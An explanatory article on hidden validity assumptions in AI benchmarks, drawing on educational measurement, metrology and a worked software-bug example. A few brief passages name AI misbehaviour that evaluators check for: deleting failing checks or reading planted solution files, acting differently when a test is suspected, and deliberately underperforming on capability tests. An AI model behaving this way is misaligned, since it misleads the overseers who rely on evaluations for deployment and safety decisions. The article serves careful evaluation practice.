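# Hidden validity assumptions in AI evaluations: how to find, test, record and revisit them

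## What a validity assumption is and why it stays hidden

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, grades its responses and turns the grades into a number. A benchmark is an evaluation that gives many models the same tasks and uses the same scoring rule for all of them. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide what is safe to release, and governments have begun to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

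By itself, an evaluation score describes how one system did on one set of tasks. Readers nearly always want to know more, such as whether the system can do a job or whether it is dangerous. Answering those questions from the score requires premises about the tasks, the grading, the system and the place where people will use it. A validity assumption is a premise that must be true for the score to support what someone concludes from it. It is hidden if the evaluators leave it out of their report.

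### From model output to headline number

The evaluation protocol is the full procedure that produces a score. It includes choosing the test items, formatting the prompts, querying the model and scoring its outputs, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government blocs.

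A hypothetical test has 500 software tasks, much like those in the benchmark SWE-bench. Each task consists of some code and a report of a bug in it. The evaluator's program puts the report into standard instructions, gives the model tools and a time limit, and collects its patch. A second program, the grader, applies the patch, runs a set of checks on the patched code, and records a 1 if they all pass or a 0 if any fails. A model's output can vary between attempts, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero, so the evaluator has the model try each task five times. This produces 2,500 ones and zeros, and the protocol needs a rule for combining them into one score.

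The rule for scoring repeated attempts can change the result substantially. Suppose the model always fixes 250 of the 500 bugs, fixes another 200 on half its attempts, and never fixes the remaining 50. The average over all attempts is 70%. If a task counts as solved after at least one success in five attempts, the expected score is 89%. If all five attempts must succeed, it is 51%. The model and its patches are the same in each case. The average describes a typical single attempt. Requiring one success in five suits a programmer who can recognise a good patch and discard the others, while requiring five in five is closer to what a company needs if it plans to install patches without reviewing them. Real tests have this problem too. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) reports that live comparisons between versions at Microsoft's search engine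 Bing gave results 20% apart depending on whether analysts grouped the data by interaction, session or person.

### The score and the claim

With the averaging rule in place, the evaluator can report the score as "the model passed on 70% of its attempts at these 500 items". A claim is a statement or decision that someone bases on a score. "The model solves 70% of software tasks" is a claim, and so is "We can let the model fix bugs without review", which a manager might well base on the same 70%.

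Claims tend to concern something that nobody can observe directly, such as programming ability, reasoning or bias. Measurement specialists call such a property a construct. The evaluator instead observes a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and broke each one into the phenomenon of interest, the task that represents it, the metric that scores the task and the resulting claim. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The reviewers judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school problems. They are less comfortable with extending the result to "logical reasoning", because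 the items also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a wrong answer could come from either.

Thomas and colleagues make the same distinction for search engines, between apparent effectiveness (what the metric shows) and actual effectiveness (what the searcher gets). Engineers can measure exactly how far a system falls short of a perfect score. It is much harder to establish how far the metric is from the searcher's experience, and Thomas and colleagues say researchers have put relatively little effort into doing so.

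### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, note that there is no universally correct definition of a repetition. An evaluator might rerun the same items, draw new items of the same kind, or use a different grader, and each choice exposes different sources of inconsistency. Rerunning the same 500 items is the easiest option and reveals the least.

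Validity is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support a given claim drawn from a score. It is a property of the claim, so calling a benchmark "valid" is imprecise. The same benchmark can support one conclusion but not another, as GSM8K does. A score must be reliable to support much of anything, but even then it may not support any claim of interest.

Suppose a medical test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The writers qualified the correct answers carefully and wrote the wrong ones quickly, so the longest option is correct in 80 questions. A ten-line program that always picks the longest option scores 80 on every run, although it has no medical knowledge. Rerunning the test would not expose the problem, and new questions from the same writers might not either, because they would probably write the options the same way. Someone has to suspect that length predicts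 the correct answer, make the options similar in length, and run the test again.

Lee and Harris explain why reliability statistics don't reveal systematic bias. Reliability measures how much random error there is, and random error averages out over repetitions. A systematic bias is the same in every repetition, so it can lower validity without changing reliability. If the bias differs between test-takers, it can even raise a reliability coefficient, because it adds to the stable differences among them.

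Eriksson and colleagues describe a real case from medical imaging, in which a model identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive images in its training data also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the tube. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%. The model had therefore done best on patients who had already been diagnosed and so had the least need of it.

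Invalid evaluations can also make a good method look bad. Hyperlinks between pages are extremely useful for web search, but several teams that tried using them in the early years of the web-search track at TREC, a long-running series of public search-engine evaluations, concluded that they did not help and probably hurt. Thomas and colleagues trace the mistake to tasks and relevance criteria that did not represent how people used the web.

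### Five assumptions behind one sentence

Return to "the model solves 70% of software tasks". For the sentence to follow from the test result, at least these five things must be true:

1. The grader is right. A patch passes the checks when it fixes the bug, and fails when it does not.
2. The model did the work. It had not met the tasks or their solutions in training, and it did not find an answer online, open a solution file that someone had left in the test environment, or delete the checks that were failing. Apart from exposure in training, these are all tricks that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to look for.
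3. The 500 items stand in fairly for "software tasks". Every item in the invented test starts from a written bug report, whereas a good deal of programming consists of working out what to build.
4. The model behaves in use as it did in the test. The Network warns that behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that a provider may serve the same model in a degraded form.
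5. Other items and other attempts would have given about the same number. For the invented results above, the usual 95% margin is about three percentage points either way, but that calculation treats the items as a random sample. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling even in part.

The claim depends on all five assumptions. An excellent grader does not help if the model has memorised the solutions. Even slight doubt about each assumption can leave the claim uncertain. If the five were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold would be 59%.

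Which assumption failures matter depends on what someone wants to conclude. Leaked answers inflate a score, which could lead a company to trust the model with bug fixes it can't handle. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool lowers the score. That does little harm to the claim "the model can do at least this much", but it seriously weakens the claim "the model cannot help anyone attack a computer network", because that claim relies on a low score. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the claim or the decision, so the same assumption may be load-bearing for one claim and not for another.

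### Why protocols look objective

Multiple-choice questions gave college entrance examiners an objectivity in scoring that essays had never allowed, according to *A Brief Recounting of the First Four Millennia of Testing* (2025). Automated AI evaluations share this advantage, which is part of their appeal. Once the items are fixed and a program does the grading, nobody has discretion over the scoring, so a laboratory cannot grade its own model leniently. Because the code is public, a rival can also run it and compare results.

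People make the judgment calls in an automated benchmark before it runs. As Eriksson and colleagues describe it, they first define the tasks, data and metrics, and the test then runs without them. For the software test, somebody chose the codebases, excluded bugs that were hard to check, set the time limit and decided that a partial fix earns no credit. Anyone can use public code to confirm that the evaluator followed the procedure, but the rerun's score depends on the same choices.

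The Network cautions that automating grading favours whatever a machine can easily score, so a convenient proxy can replace the construct the evaluator cared about. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it.

### Why the assumptions go unstated

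Convention is much of the reason these assumptions stay hidden. A benchmark often appears alongside a new model, and if the model becomes popular, other researchers cite the benchmark too. Eriksson and colleagues describe tests becoming standard this way without their makers intending it. Researchers then have to explain why they avoided the test, but not why they used it. Many papers that introduce new benchmarks, perhaps most, also don't discuss the underlying assumptions. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the 445 papers they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers say it does. That figure is generous, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

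Education researchers have the same habit, though they have worried about measurement for much longer. Lee and Harris observe that investigators often choose a reliability statistic without thinking seriously about what would count as a repetition, and so make assumptions "whether intentionally or unintentionally". Coefficient alpha, a common reliability statistic, needs only a single sitting of a test, so it does not account for how scores vary from day to day. If that variation matters to the decision, alpha is likely to make the test look more dependable than it is.

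Other assumptions get lost when people reuse a test for a new purpose. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bars calculators, so its writers sensibly choose numbers that students can work with by hand. An evaluator who uses the questions to measure a model's general mathematical ability assumes, probably without noticing, that the size of the numbers makes no difference. Bean and colleagues use this case to warn that results on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers. The exam's writers knew why the numbers were small, but the questions don't include the reason. This problem could often arise, since 38.2% of the benchmarks in the review drew on human exams and other existing material.

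Some conditions were so obviously true when someone built the test that stating them would have seemed odd. One is that the model has not read the answers. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website (the experiment is reported by Eriksson and colleagues). The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones posted later. The most likely explanation is that the older problems and their solutions were in its training data, so problems that tested skill when they were new now tested this model's memory, even though their wording had not changed. A quiz written for models that could only answer from memory also measures something different when an evaluator gives it to a model with a web browser.

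In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### The order of work

To find hidden assumptions, an evaluator starts with the claim the score is meant to support, because which assumptions matter depends on that claim. The evaluator writes down the claim and the steps that lead to it from the score, a method called the argument-based approach to validation in educational testing. The evaluator then looks for unstated assumptions that those steps depend on.

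Evaluators test validity assumptions starting inside the protocol, with the items and the grader. They then test assumptions about the system's behaviour under test, the statistical model and the meaning of the score, and finally about whether the result holds in use. They enter each assumption in an assumption record, which gives the evidence for it, the tests it has undergone and its current status. The record also lists triggers, which are events such as a model update or a test set leak that require the evaluator to check an assumption again. An outside reviewer can use the record to challenge the claim one assumption at a time.

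## Stating the claim and the steps from score to claim

Evaluators seldom receive a claim in a form they can check. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and company blog posts, which highlight results on selected benchmarks. A reader may get a phrase like "agentic coding" and a number, and has to work out the full claim from these.

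In the software example, the manager wanted to say "We can let the model fix bugs without review". Written in full, the claim might be: "If we give this version of the model our customers' bug reports about our billing software, with the same tools as in the test, and install its first patch for each bug without reading it, we will be better off than if a programmer reviewed every patch." This is clumsy, but a reviewer can challenge each part of it. "This version" excludes next month's update. Because the claim is about the "first patch", the manager can't support it with the 89% figure, which was measured with five attempts allowed. The manager must also compare costs to show that the company would be "better off".

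### Kane's four inferences

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed a method for checking claims of this kind. In his 1990 report *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, he complained that his profession's standards called for plenty of evidence for validity but gave little help in deciding which evidence to gather, so people were likely to collect whatever was easiest.

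Kane's remedy was to treat the interpretation of a score as an argument, with the score as a premise and the claim as the conclusion. The evaluator writes out the inferences that connect them and the assumptions each inference needs, then uses these to decide what evidence to look for. Kane typically uses four inferences, which Cook and Hatala (2016) explain for medical educators in *Validation of educational assessments*. Scoring leads from what the test-taker did to a score. Generalization leads from that score to how the test-taker would do across all the tasks the test might have contained. Extrapolation leads from there to performance in real life, and the decision inference leads from that performance to an action.

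The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms for the parts of an argument are useful here. In his best-known example, which Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) retell in *The interpretation-use argument*, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject. Harry's birthplace is the data. The warrant is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects, and the nationality laws behind the rule are its backing. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would defeat the conclusion anyway, such as Harry having become an American citizen. Raymond and colleagues chain several such arguments together, using the conclusion of each as the data for the next.

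For the software test, which gave an average of 70%, the chain looks like this:

| Inference | Data and conclusion | Assumption | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model wrote this patch, so it gets a 1 or a 0 | Patches pass the checks if they fix the bug, and otherwise fail | The checks miss a new bug that the patch introduces |
| Generalization | It passed on 70% of attempts at these 500 tasks, so it would pass on about 70% at other tasks of the same kind | The 500 tasks are a fair sample, and the model has no special advantage on them | The model saw the solutions in training |
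| Extrapolation | It would fix 70% of bugs like those in the test, so it will fix about 70% of the company's billing bugs | The company's bugs are about as hard as the test's, and the model works the same way in both places | Customers write vaguer reports than the test's authors did |
| Decision | It will fix 70% of the billing bugs, so the company should install its patches unread | Failed patches do less damage than reviews cost | One failed patch charges every customer twice |

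Leaked solutions appear under generalization because a model's success with a memorised patch is poor evidence that it can fix bugs whose solutions it has never seen. The grade is still correct, because the patch fixes the bug.

The decision inference needs information that the score does not contain. Suppose a review costs $60 of a programmer's time and catches every bad patch. Since three patches in ten fail, dropping the review saves money only if the average failed patch does less than $200 of damage. The grader records a 0 both for a patch that leaves the bug unchanged and for one that deletes the customer database, so the manager could not estimate the damage from the score even if the grader and the sample of tasks were perfect.

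Cook and Hatala give a medical example of the same gap. The prostate-specific antigen test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. The test often gives high readings in men without cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. It is still useful for monitoring patients after diagnosis and treatment.

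Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) makes the general point that evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use that depends on it, and that rejecting the use does not necessarily undermine the interpretation. The model may still fix 70% of the company's bugs even if the manager is wrong about the cost of failed patches, but an error in the grader would put every later step in the chain in doubt.

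### Defining the concept before building the test

The scoring assumption in the table contains a vague phrase, "fix the bug." A model might stop a program from crashing by hiding the error. Unless someone has decided whether that counts as a fix, nobody can say whether the grader scored it correctly.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers often skip this decision. They adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences. A background concept is the broad collection of meanings people attach to a term. A systematized concept is an explicit definition that specifies what to look for and how to combine the observations. Measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines or a grading program, put the definition into practice, and measurements are the results. AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes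 it hard to know exactly what they have measured.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might start by choosing groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then lists linguistic patterns that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and defines the score as the number of times these patterns occur. All of this can happen before anyone writes code. At this stage, people from the chosen groups can object that the list leaves out slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational". They would find it much harder to spot the same omissions by inspecting a finished classifier.

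StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to apply it. Wallach and colleagues point out that the workers may disagree about whether a factually true generalization about a group is a stereotype.

Even word-for-word copying needs a definition. Someone measuring how much training data a model repeats has to decide whether a match must be at least 30 or 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and whether a translation counts. With the longer threshold, the reported amount of copying can only stay the same or fall, even though the model hasn't changed.

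### How far the claim goes beyond the score

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on people who use benchmarks that somebody else built. These users cannot redesign the test, but they can ask which claims its scores support. In the paper's process, they first decide whether the claim is about a construct or about something directly observable, which the paper calls a criterion. If the claim is about a criterion, they next ask whether the test measured that criterion. If it measured something else, they ask whether the score predicts the criterion directly or only through a construct.

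They apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim they consider is that a system can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects. GPQA measures this directly, so the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subjects and that the result would hold in other settings. Subject experts wrote the questions and did considerably better on them than non-experts, which is good evidence that the questions require specialised knowledge. The questions may still leave out some topics.

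A broader claim is that the system can answer graduate-level scientific questions in general. That claim needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, for example on the exams of graduate programmes. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

The broadest claim is that the system has general reasoning abilities. To support it, the evaluator must show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and do not simply reflect memorised knowledge. GPQA's creators began to test this by giving the questions to non-experts who could use Google, but some of the non-experts' failures may have come from the time limit.

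In Kane's scheme, a claim about a construct needs an extra inference. According to Raymond and colleagues, researchers who design language tests routinely add one, called explanation, between generalization and extrapolation. It is the inference that the ability named in the claim produced the scores. Adding it is consistent with Kane's statement that the usual four inferences were "intended as examples and not as a checklist".

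Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to define a concept before measuring it. Salaudeen and colleagues think a test can sometimes be useful without an agreed definition. If scores on mathematical olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook linear algebra, someone who only cares about linear algebra can use them without settling what mathematical reasoning is. That seems right for claims about observable results, and it avoids a lot of argument. It doesn't help a developer who says a model "reasons", because there is nothing to predict until someone has said what reasoning looks like. It is also hard to tell when a correlation that nobody can explain will stop holding, which is a serious weakness when models change every few months.

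### Claims about ability and rank

Not every claim depends on all the steps from score to claim. "The model can fix a bug of this kind" is true if the model produced one working patch without copying it, whether or not the other 499 tasks were a fair sample. "The model will fix 70% of our bugs" requires scoring, generalization and extrapolation to hold closely enough for the 70% figure to be accurate.

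The claim "model A is better than model B" requires weaker assumptions than a claim about a model's percentage score, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out. Suppose 30 of the 500 tasks have faulty checks that reject every patch. Each model then loses up to six percentage points. If both lose about the same amount, their order is still right even though both scores are too low. The evaluator only has to assume that the grader's errors do not favour one model enough to change the order.

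In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt presents evidence that model rankings transfer between datasets better than accuracy figures do. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images from ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings carry over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not transfer in this way, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks mainly produce knowledge about rankings.

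This evidence is strong for image classifiers trained on the same data. Hardt doubts that it extends to language models, whose developers train them on different and often undisclosed text. A weaker model may rank higher because its training included more material that resembled the test. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tests a version of this remedy that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training data. Models ranked differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, before this preparation, but the rankings agreed much more closely afterward. The method also preserved the order of models on a pair of benchmarks that already agreed. These results fit Hardt's explanation, but the new ranking supports a different claim from the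 original one because it shows which model does best after preparation. A customer who will use the model without this preparation may care more about the original ranking.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A comes first on two tasks and B second on both, while on a third task B comes first and A second, so A has the better average rank. Now add two weaker models that finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third. A falls from second to fourth on that task, and B now has the better average, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way.

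Language models used as judges may not preserve the order either, since they tend to favour their own output. Statistical corrections based on a few human labels offer limited help. Hardt says that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

A sound ranking would still not settle the manager's question. The best model available may not be good enough to work without review.

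### Claims that a model cannot do something

Claims of inability are the hardest to support with a test. Kane's 1990 report gives the example of an algebra test that places students in either calculus or a remedial course. The reasoning is that calculus requires algebra and a student with a low score lacks it, so the student is not ready for calculus. Kane notes that the test could be a poor guide to readiness if the calculus teacher also teaches the necessary algebra. It would still measure algebra correctly, but some students with low scores would do fine in calculus.

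Safety evaluations often rely on the same reasoning. Evaluators cannot let a model attack a hospital's network, so they give it a proxy task, such as writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. They then argue as follows:

1. To break into the network, an attacker must be able to write an exploit.
2. The model cannot write an exploit.
3. Therefore the model cannot break into the network.

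The logic is valid, so any mistake must be in the premises. Suppose the model cannot write exploits, however much help it gets, but it can write an email that persuades a nurse to reveal a password, and then log in. The second premise is true and the conclusion is false, because writing an exploit is only one way in. The evaluators could test every route they can think of, or look for an ability that all the routes require. Either way, they need good reason to think they have not missed a route.

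A harder proxy task does not solve this problem. A model's failure at a very hard task is little evidence that it would fail at an easier one, unless the easier one depends on the harder one. The ideal proxy for an inability claim is an easy task that every attacker has to complete. A model that succeeds at such a task may still be unable to carry out an attack, since it has met only one requirement.

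The second premise can also be false. Suppose the model writes a working exploit on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator who allows ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, and might well report that the model can't write one. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Better prompts, tools or additional training could raise the success rate further, and a model that deliberately performed badly would make the test result even more misleading. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) asks developers to defend both their choice of proxy tasks and the effort they put into drawing out the model's abilities.

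No finite test can establish that a model cannot do something under any conditions. Evaluators can report that a team with a stated budget, set of tools and amount of time failed to get the model to do it. To reach a conclusion about safety, they must also argue that likely attackers have no better resources, which requires evidence about attackers as well as the model.

### Deciding which inferences to check

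One objection is that a complete argument soon becomes unmanageable. Raymond and colleagues identified six inferences and 30 assumptions in a single assessment of exercise physiology students on clinical placements, before they had collected the evidence to test them. They admit that some people may find this complexity overwhelming. Checking the assumptions doesn't necessarily shorten the list, because each new study depends on assumptions of its own. Kane acknowledged that an attempt to check everything would therefore go on forever.

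Kane answers that scientists face the same problem and usually manage. A psychologist who times people's reactions with an electronic clock relies on a good deal of physics but tests it only when there is a particular reason to doubt it. Evaluators can likewise take some assumptions for granted. Kane would have them concentrate on assumptions that existing evidence or a plausible alternative explanation calls into question, that critics have challenged, or that have no evidence behind them. The weakest assumptions limit the strength of the whole argument, so more support for one that everyone already accepts adds very little.

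Suppose a claim depends on four independent assumptions, three with a 95% chance of being true and one with a 50% chance. The chance that all four are true is about 43%. Evidence that raises one of the 95% chances to 99% increases this to only 45%, while evidence that raises the 50% chance to 80% increases it to 69%. Evaluators can seldom estimate these chances reliably, but a rough ranking is usually enough to choose which assumption to check next.

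A doubtful assumption is worth investigating only if the conclusion depends on it. In the software example, the manager might be unsure whether the true success rate is 68% or 72%, but neither figure would settle whether to drop the review. Knowing how much damage failed patches do could settle it, so the manager should look at a sample of them before paying for another 500 tasks. The manager could also keep the review and claim only that the model saves programmers time. That claim depends on how long the reviews take, but not on whether unread patches are safe.

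The recent paper *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* examined a tool for assessing surgical teams as they set up a robot. It found support for scoring and for generalization across raters, partial support for extrapolation to real practice, and the least support for decisions. It concluded that the tool was suitable for giving trainees feedback, but that the evidence did not yet justify using it for accreditation.

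Concentrating on the weak assumptions that a claim depends on makes the work manageable, but evaluators can only prioritize assumptions they have noticed, and they may have missed the weakest one. Kane considered hidden assumptions particularly troublesome and thought outside critics could be especially helpful in finding them.

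## Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

People who build machine-learning systems often look for their assumptions only after something surprises them. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 engineers, data scientists, managers and others about how they recognise and handle assumptions. One technical lead's team makes some assumptions about its data, builds a model, and checks for leaked answers if the results are better than expected. Another interviewee gets suspicious when data fall too neatly into categories.

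A surprising score is a good reason to look for unwritten assumptions, but a false assumption can also produce the score everyone expected. If the manager in the software example expects about 70% and a faulty grader gives 70%, nobody will investigate.

Interviewees who did notice an assumption could easily lose track of it. They might put it in a change log or tracker, usually without the reasoning behind it. One described rewriting an assumption until it was short and clear, then forgetting what had prompted it. Mothilal and colleagues suggest writing each assumption next to the goal it serves. In their example, from Google's report on its language model PaLM 2, a standard questionnaire asked whether the developers had prioritized any groups when choosing annotators, and they answered "No". If the goal was inclusive hiring, that answer relies on at least three unstated premises: that all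 groups start out equally represented, that doing nothing is better than adjusting the balance, and that hiring without priorities leads to inclusive hiring.

The researchers chose their 22 interviewees from 52 volunteers, so the study can't show how common these habits are. They also haven't tested whether their format helps, and it only applies once somebody has identified an assumption. Evaluators can borrow ways to identify assumptions from older fields, where people have had more time to learn from mistakes.

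### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Early physicists couldn't check a thermometer against the true temperature, because they knew temperatures only from thermometers. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, breaks the problem into four steps. We want to know a quantity X, such as temperature. We can't observe X, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law that connects X to Y. To test the law, we would have to know X already. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination, and an evaluator who infers programming ability from test scores faces it too.

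Instrument makers could mark thermometers filled with different liquids to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the readings differed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer read 26°C.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by creating temperatures he could calculate. A mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should be halfway between them, which was 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler, and nobody could tell who was right without a trustworthy thermometer.

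In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers didn't agree. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. The type of glass affected the reading, and the name "mercury thermometer" doesn't specify it. But two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

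Evaluators can copy Regnault's test without knowing a model's true ability. They give two teams the same written description of a benchmark, have each team build it separately, and run the same model on both versions. If the scores differ by more than chance allows, the description leaves out something that affects the scores, just as the description "mercury thermometer" left out something that affected the readings.

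Agreement is weaker evidence, because two types of thermometer could each pass Regnault's test and still disagree with each other. It can also be misleading. Critics of the potter Josiah Wedgwood's scale for furnace temperatures had several rival standards that agreed with one another, but Chang judged each to be "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" (quoted in the NYU notes).

Instruments that work in the same way may share a bias. The usual remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, is to check an instrument against one that works on a different principle, such as a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer. Two coding benchmarks that both run automatic checks may also share a bias, so it would be more informative to compare one of them with experienced programmers' judgments of the same patches than with the other benchmark.

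In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013), the philosopher Eran Tal describes how scientists got out of the circle. They used a crude standard to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first. Every step still relied on assumptions, but the instruments and the theory came to fit together better.

### Describing how the score came about

Tal and other philosophers who hold model-based accounts of measurement distinguish an instrument's indications, such as digits on a display or marks on a questionnaire, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the thing measured. To infer the outcome from the indications, people need a description of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings together produced the indications. Item response models, which relate test answers to ability, are mathematical descriptions of this kind. If the description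 changes, the same indications can lead to a different outcome.

The 2,500 ones and zeros in the software test are indications. With 1,750 ones, the score is 70%. Suppose a slow server cut off 125 attempts before the model had finished. If the evaluator's description of the test includes the server, those attempts are missing data, and the model passed 1,750 of 2,375, or 74%. If the claim is about the model running on that server, 70% is still correct.

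Specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, have turned this kind of description into a routine called an uncertainty budget. Bokulich and Parker, in *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, set out the steps from the international guides:

1. Define the quantity to be measured.
2. Write down how it relates to what the instrument records.
3. List everything else that could affect the result. The guides offer prompts, including unrepresentative samples, drifting instruments, and approximations in the method.
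4. Correct for the effects whose size is well understood, and estimate how much uncertainty the others add.
5. Ask whether the resulting description is good enough.

Bokulich and Parker give the example of measuring a piece of string with a metal tape. The tape's calibration adds only 0.2 mm of uncertainty, but the string not lying straight adds 3 mm, and stretching and frayed ends add 2 mm each. Squaring all eight uncertainties, adding them and taking the square root gives a combined uncertainty of 4.2 mm, which a better-calibrated tape would barely reduce.

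A budget for the software test might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error, in percentage points | How the evaluator estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the 500 tasks | 1.5 | Spread of results between tasks |
| Wording of the instructions | 2.0 | Reruns with ten other wordings |
| Mistakes by the grader | 2.5 | Programmers rechecked a sample of patches |
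| Server speed | 1.0 | Reruns at different times of day |
| Combined | 3.7 | Square root of the sum of squares |

The choice of tasks alone gives a 95% margin of about three points either way, and all the sources in the uncertainty budget together give about seven. Using four times as many tasks would halve the uncertainty from task choice but reduce the combined standard uncertainty only from 3.7 to 3.4 points, so the evaluator would do better to work on the grader. Adding the squares of the uncertainties assumes that the sources are independent, which also needs checking.

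The rows that nobody can fill in are the most useful for finding hidden assumptions. An evaluator who reports only a sampling margin has in effect entered zero for every other source, an assumption few people would defend if they had to write it down.

Some uncertainty comes from the definition in step 1. The JCGM, the committee responsible for the international guides, calls this definitional uncertainty and attributes it to "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand", where the measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. A metal bar expands as it warms, so "the length of the bar" has no precise value until somebody specifies a temperature. Similarly, "the share of tasks the model solves" is vague until somebody specifies how many of the five attempts must succeed, and rerunning the evaluation won't settle that. An evaluator can look for such gaps by asking several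 colleagues to separately define what counts as solving a task, then scoring the same patches by each definition.

Calibration, the comparison of an instrument with a reference, needs the same care. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) emphasises defining the measurand (the quantity being measured) and stating the conditions under which the results are valid. If programmers have checked a grader only on short Python patches, they have not calibrated it for longer patches or other languages.

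### When two laboratories disagree

An uncertainty budget includes only the sources of uncertainty that somebody thought of. Comparing results from different laboratories can reveal that others exist. Several laboratories measure the same thing and state their uncertainties, then check whether their results differ by more than those uncertainties allow. The chemists Michael Thompson and Stephen Ellison called the excess disagreement "dark uncertainty" because its effects are visible but its source is not.

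Suppose two teams test the same model on what they believe is the same benchmark. One reports a score of 62 and the other 71, each with a standard error of 2. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The gap of 9 is 3.2 times that, and chance would produce a gap that big less than once in 500 comparisons. If both teams used the same tasks, they share some sampling error, which makes the gap even harder to explain by chance.

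We can also estimate the size of the missing part. Two results that are 9 points apart have a variance of 9²/2, or 40.5. The stated errors account for 2², or 4, of this. The remaining 36.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 points, three times the error each team reported. This figure is very rough because it comes from only two teams, but their tests probably differ in some condition that neither team listed.

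The results average 66.5, with a standard error of 1.4 based on the stated errors alone and 4.5 once the dark uncertainty is included. It would therefore be a mistake to average the results without investigating further.

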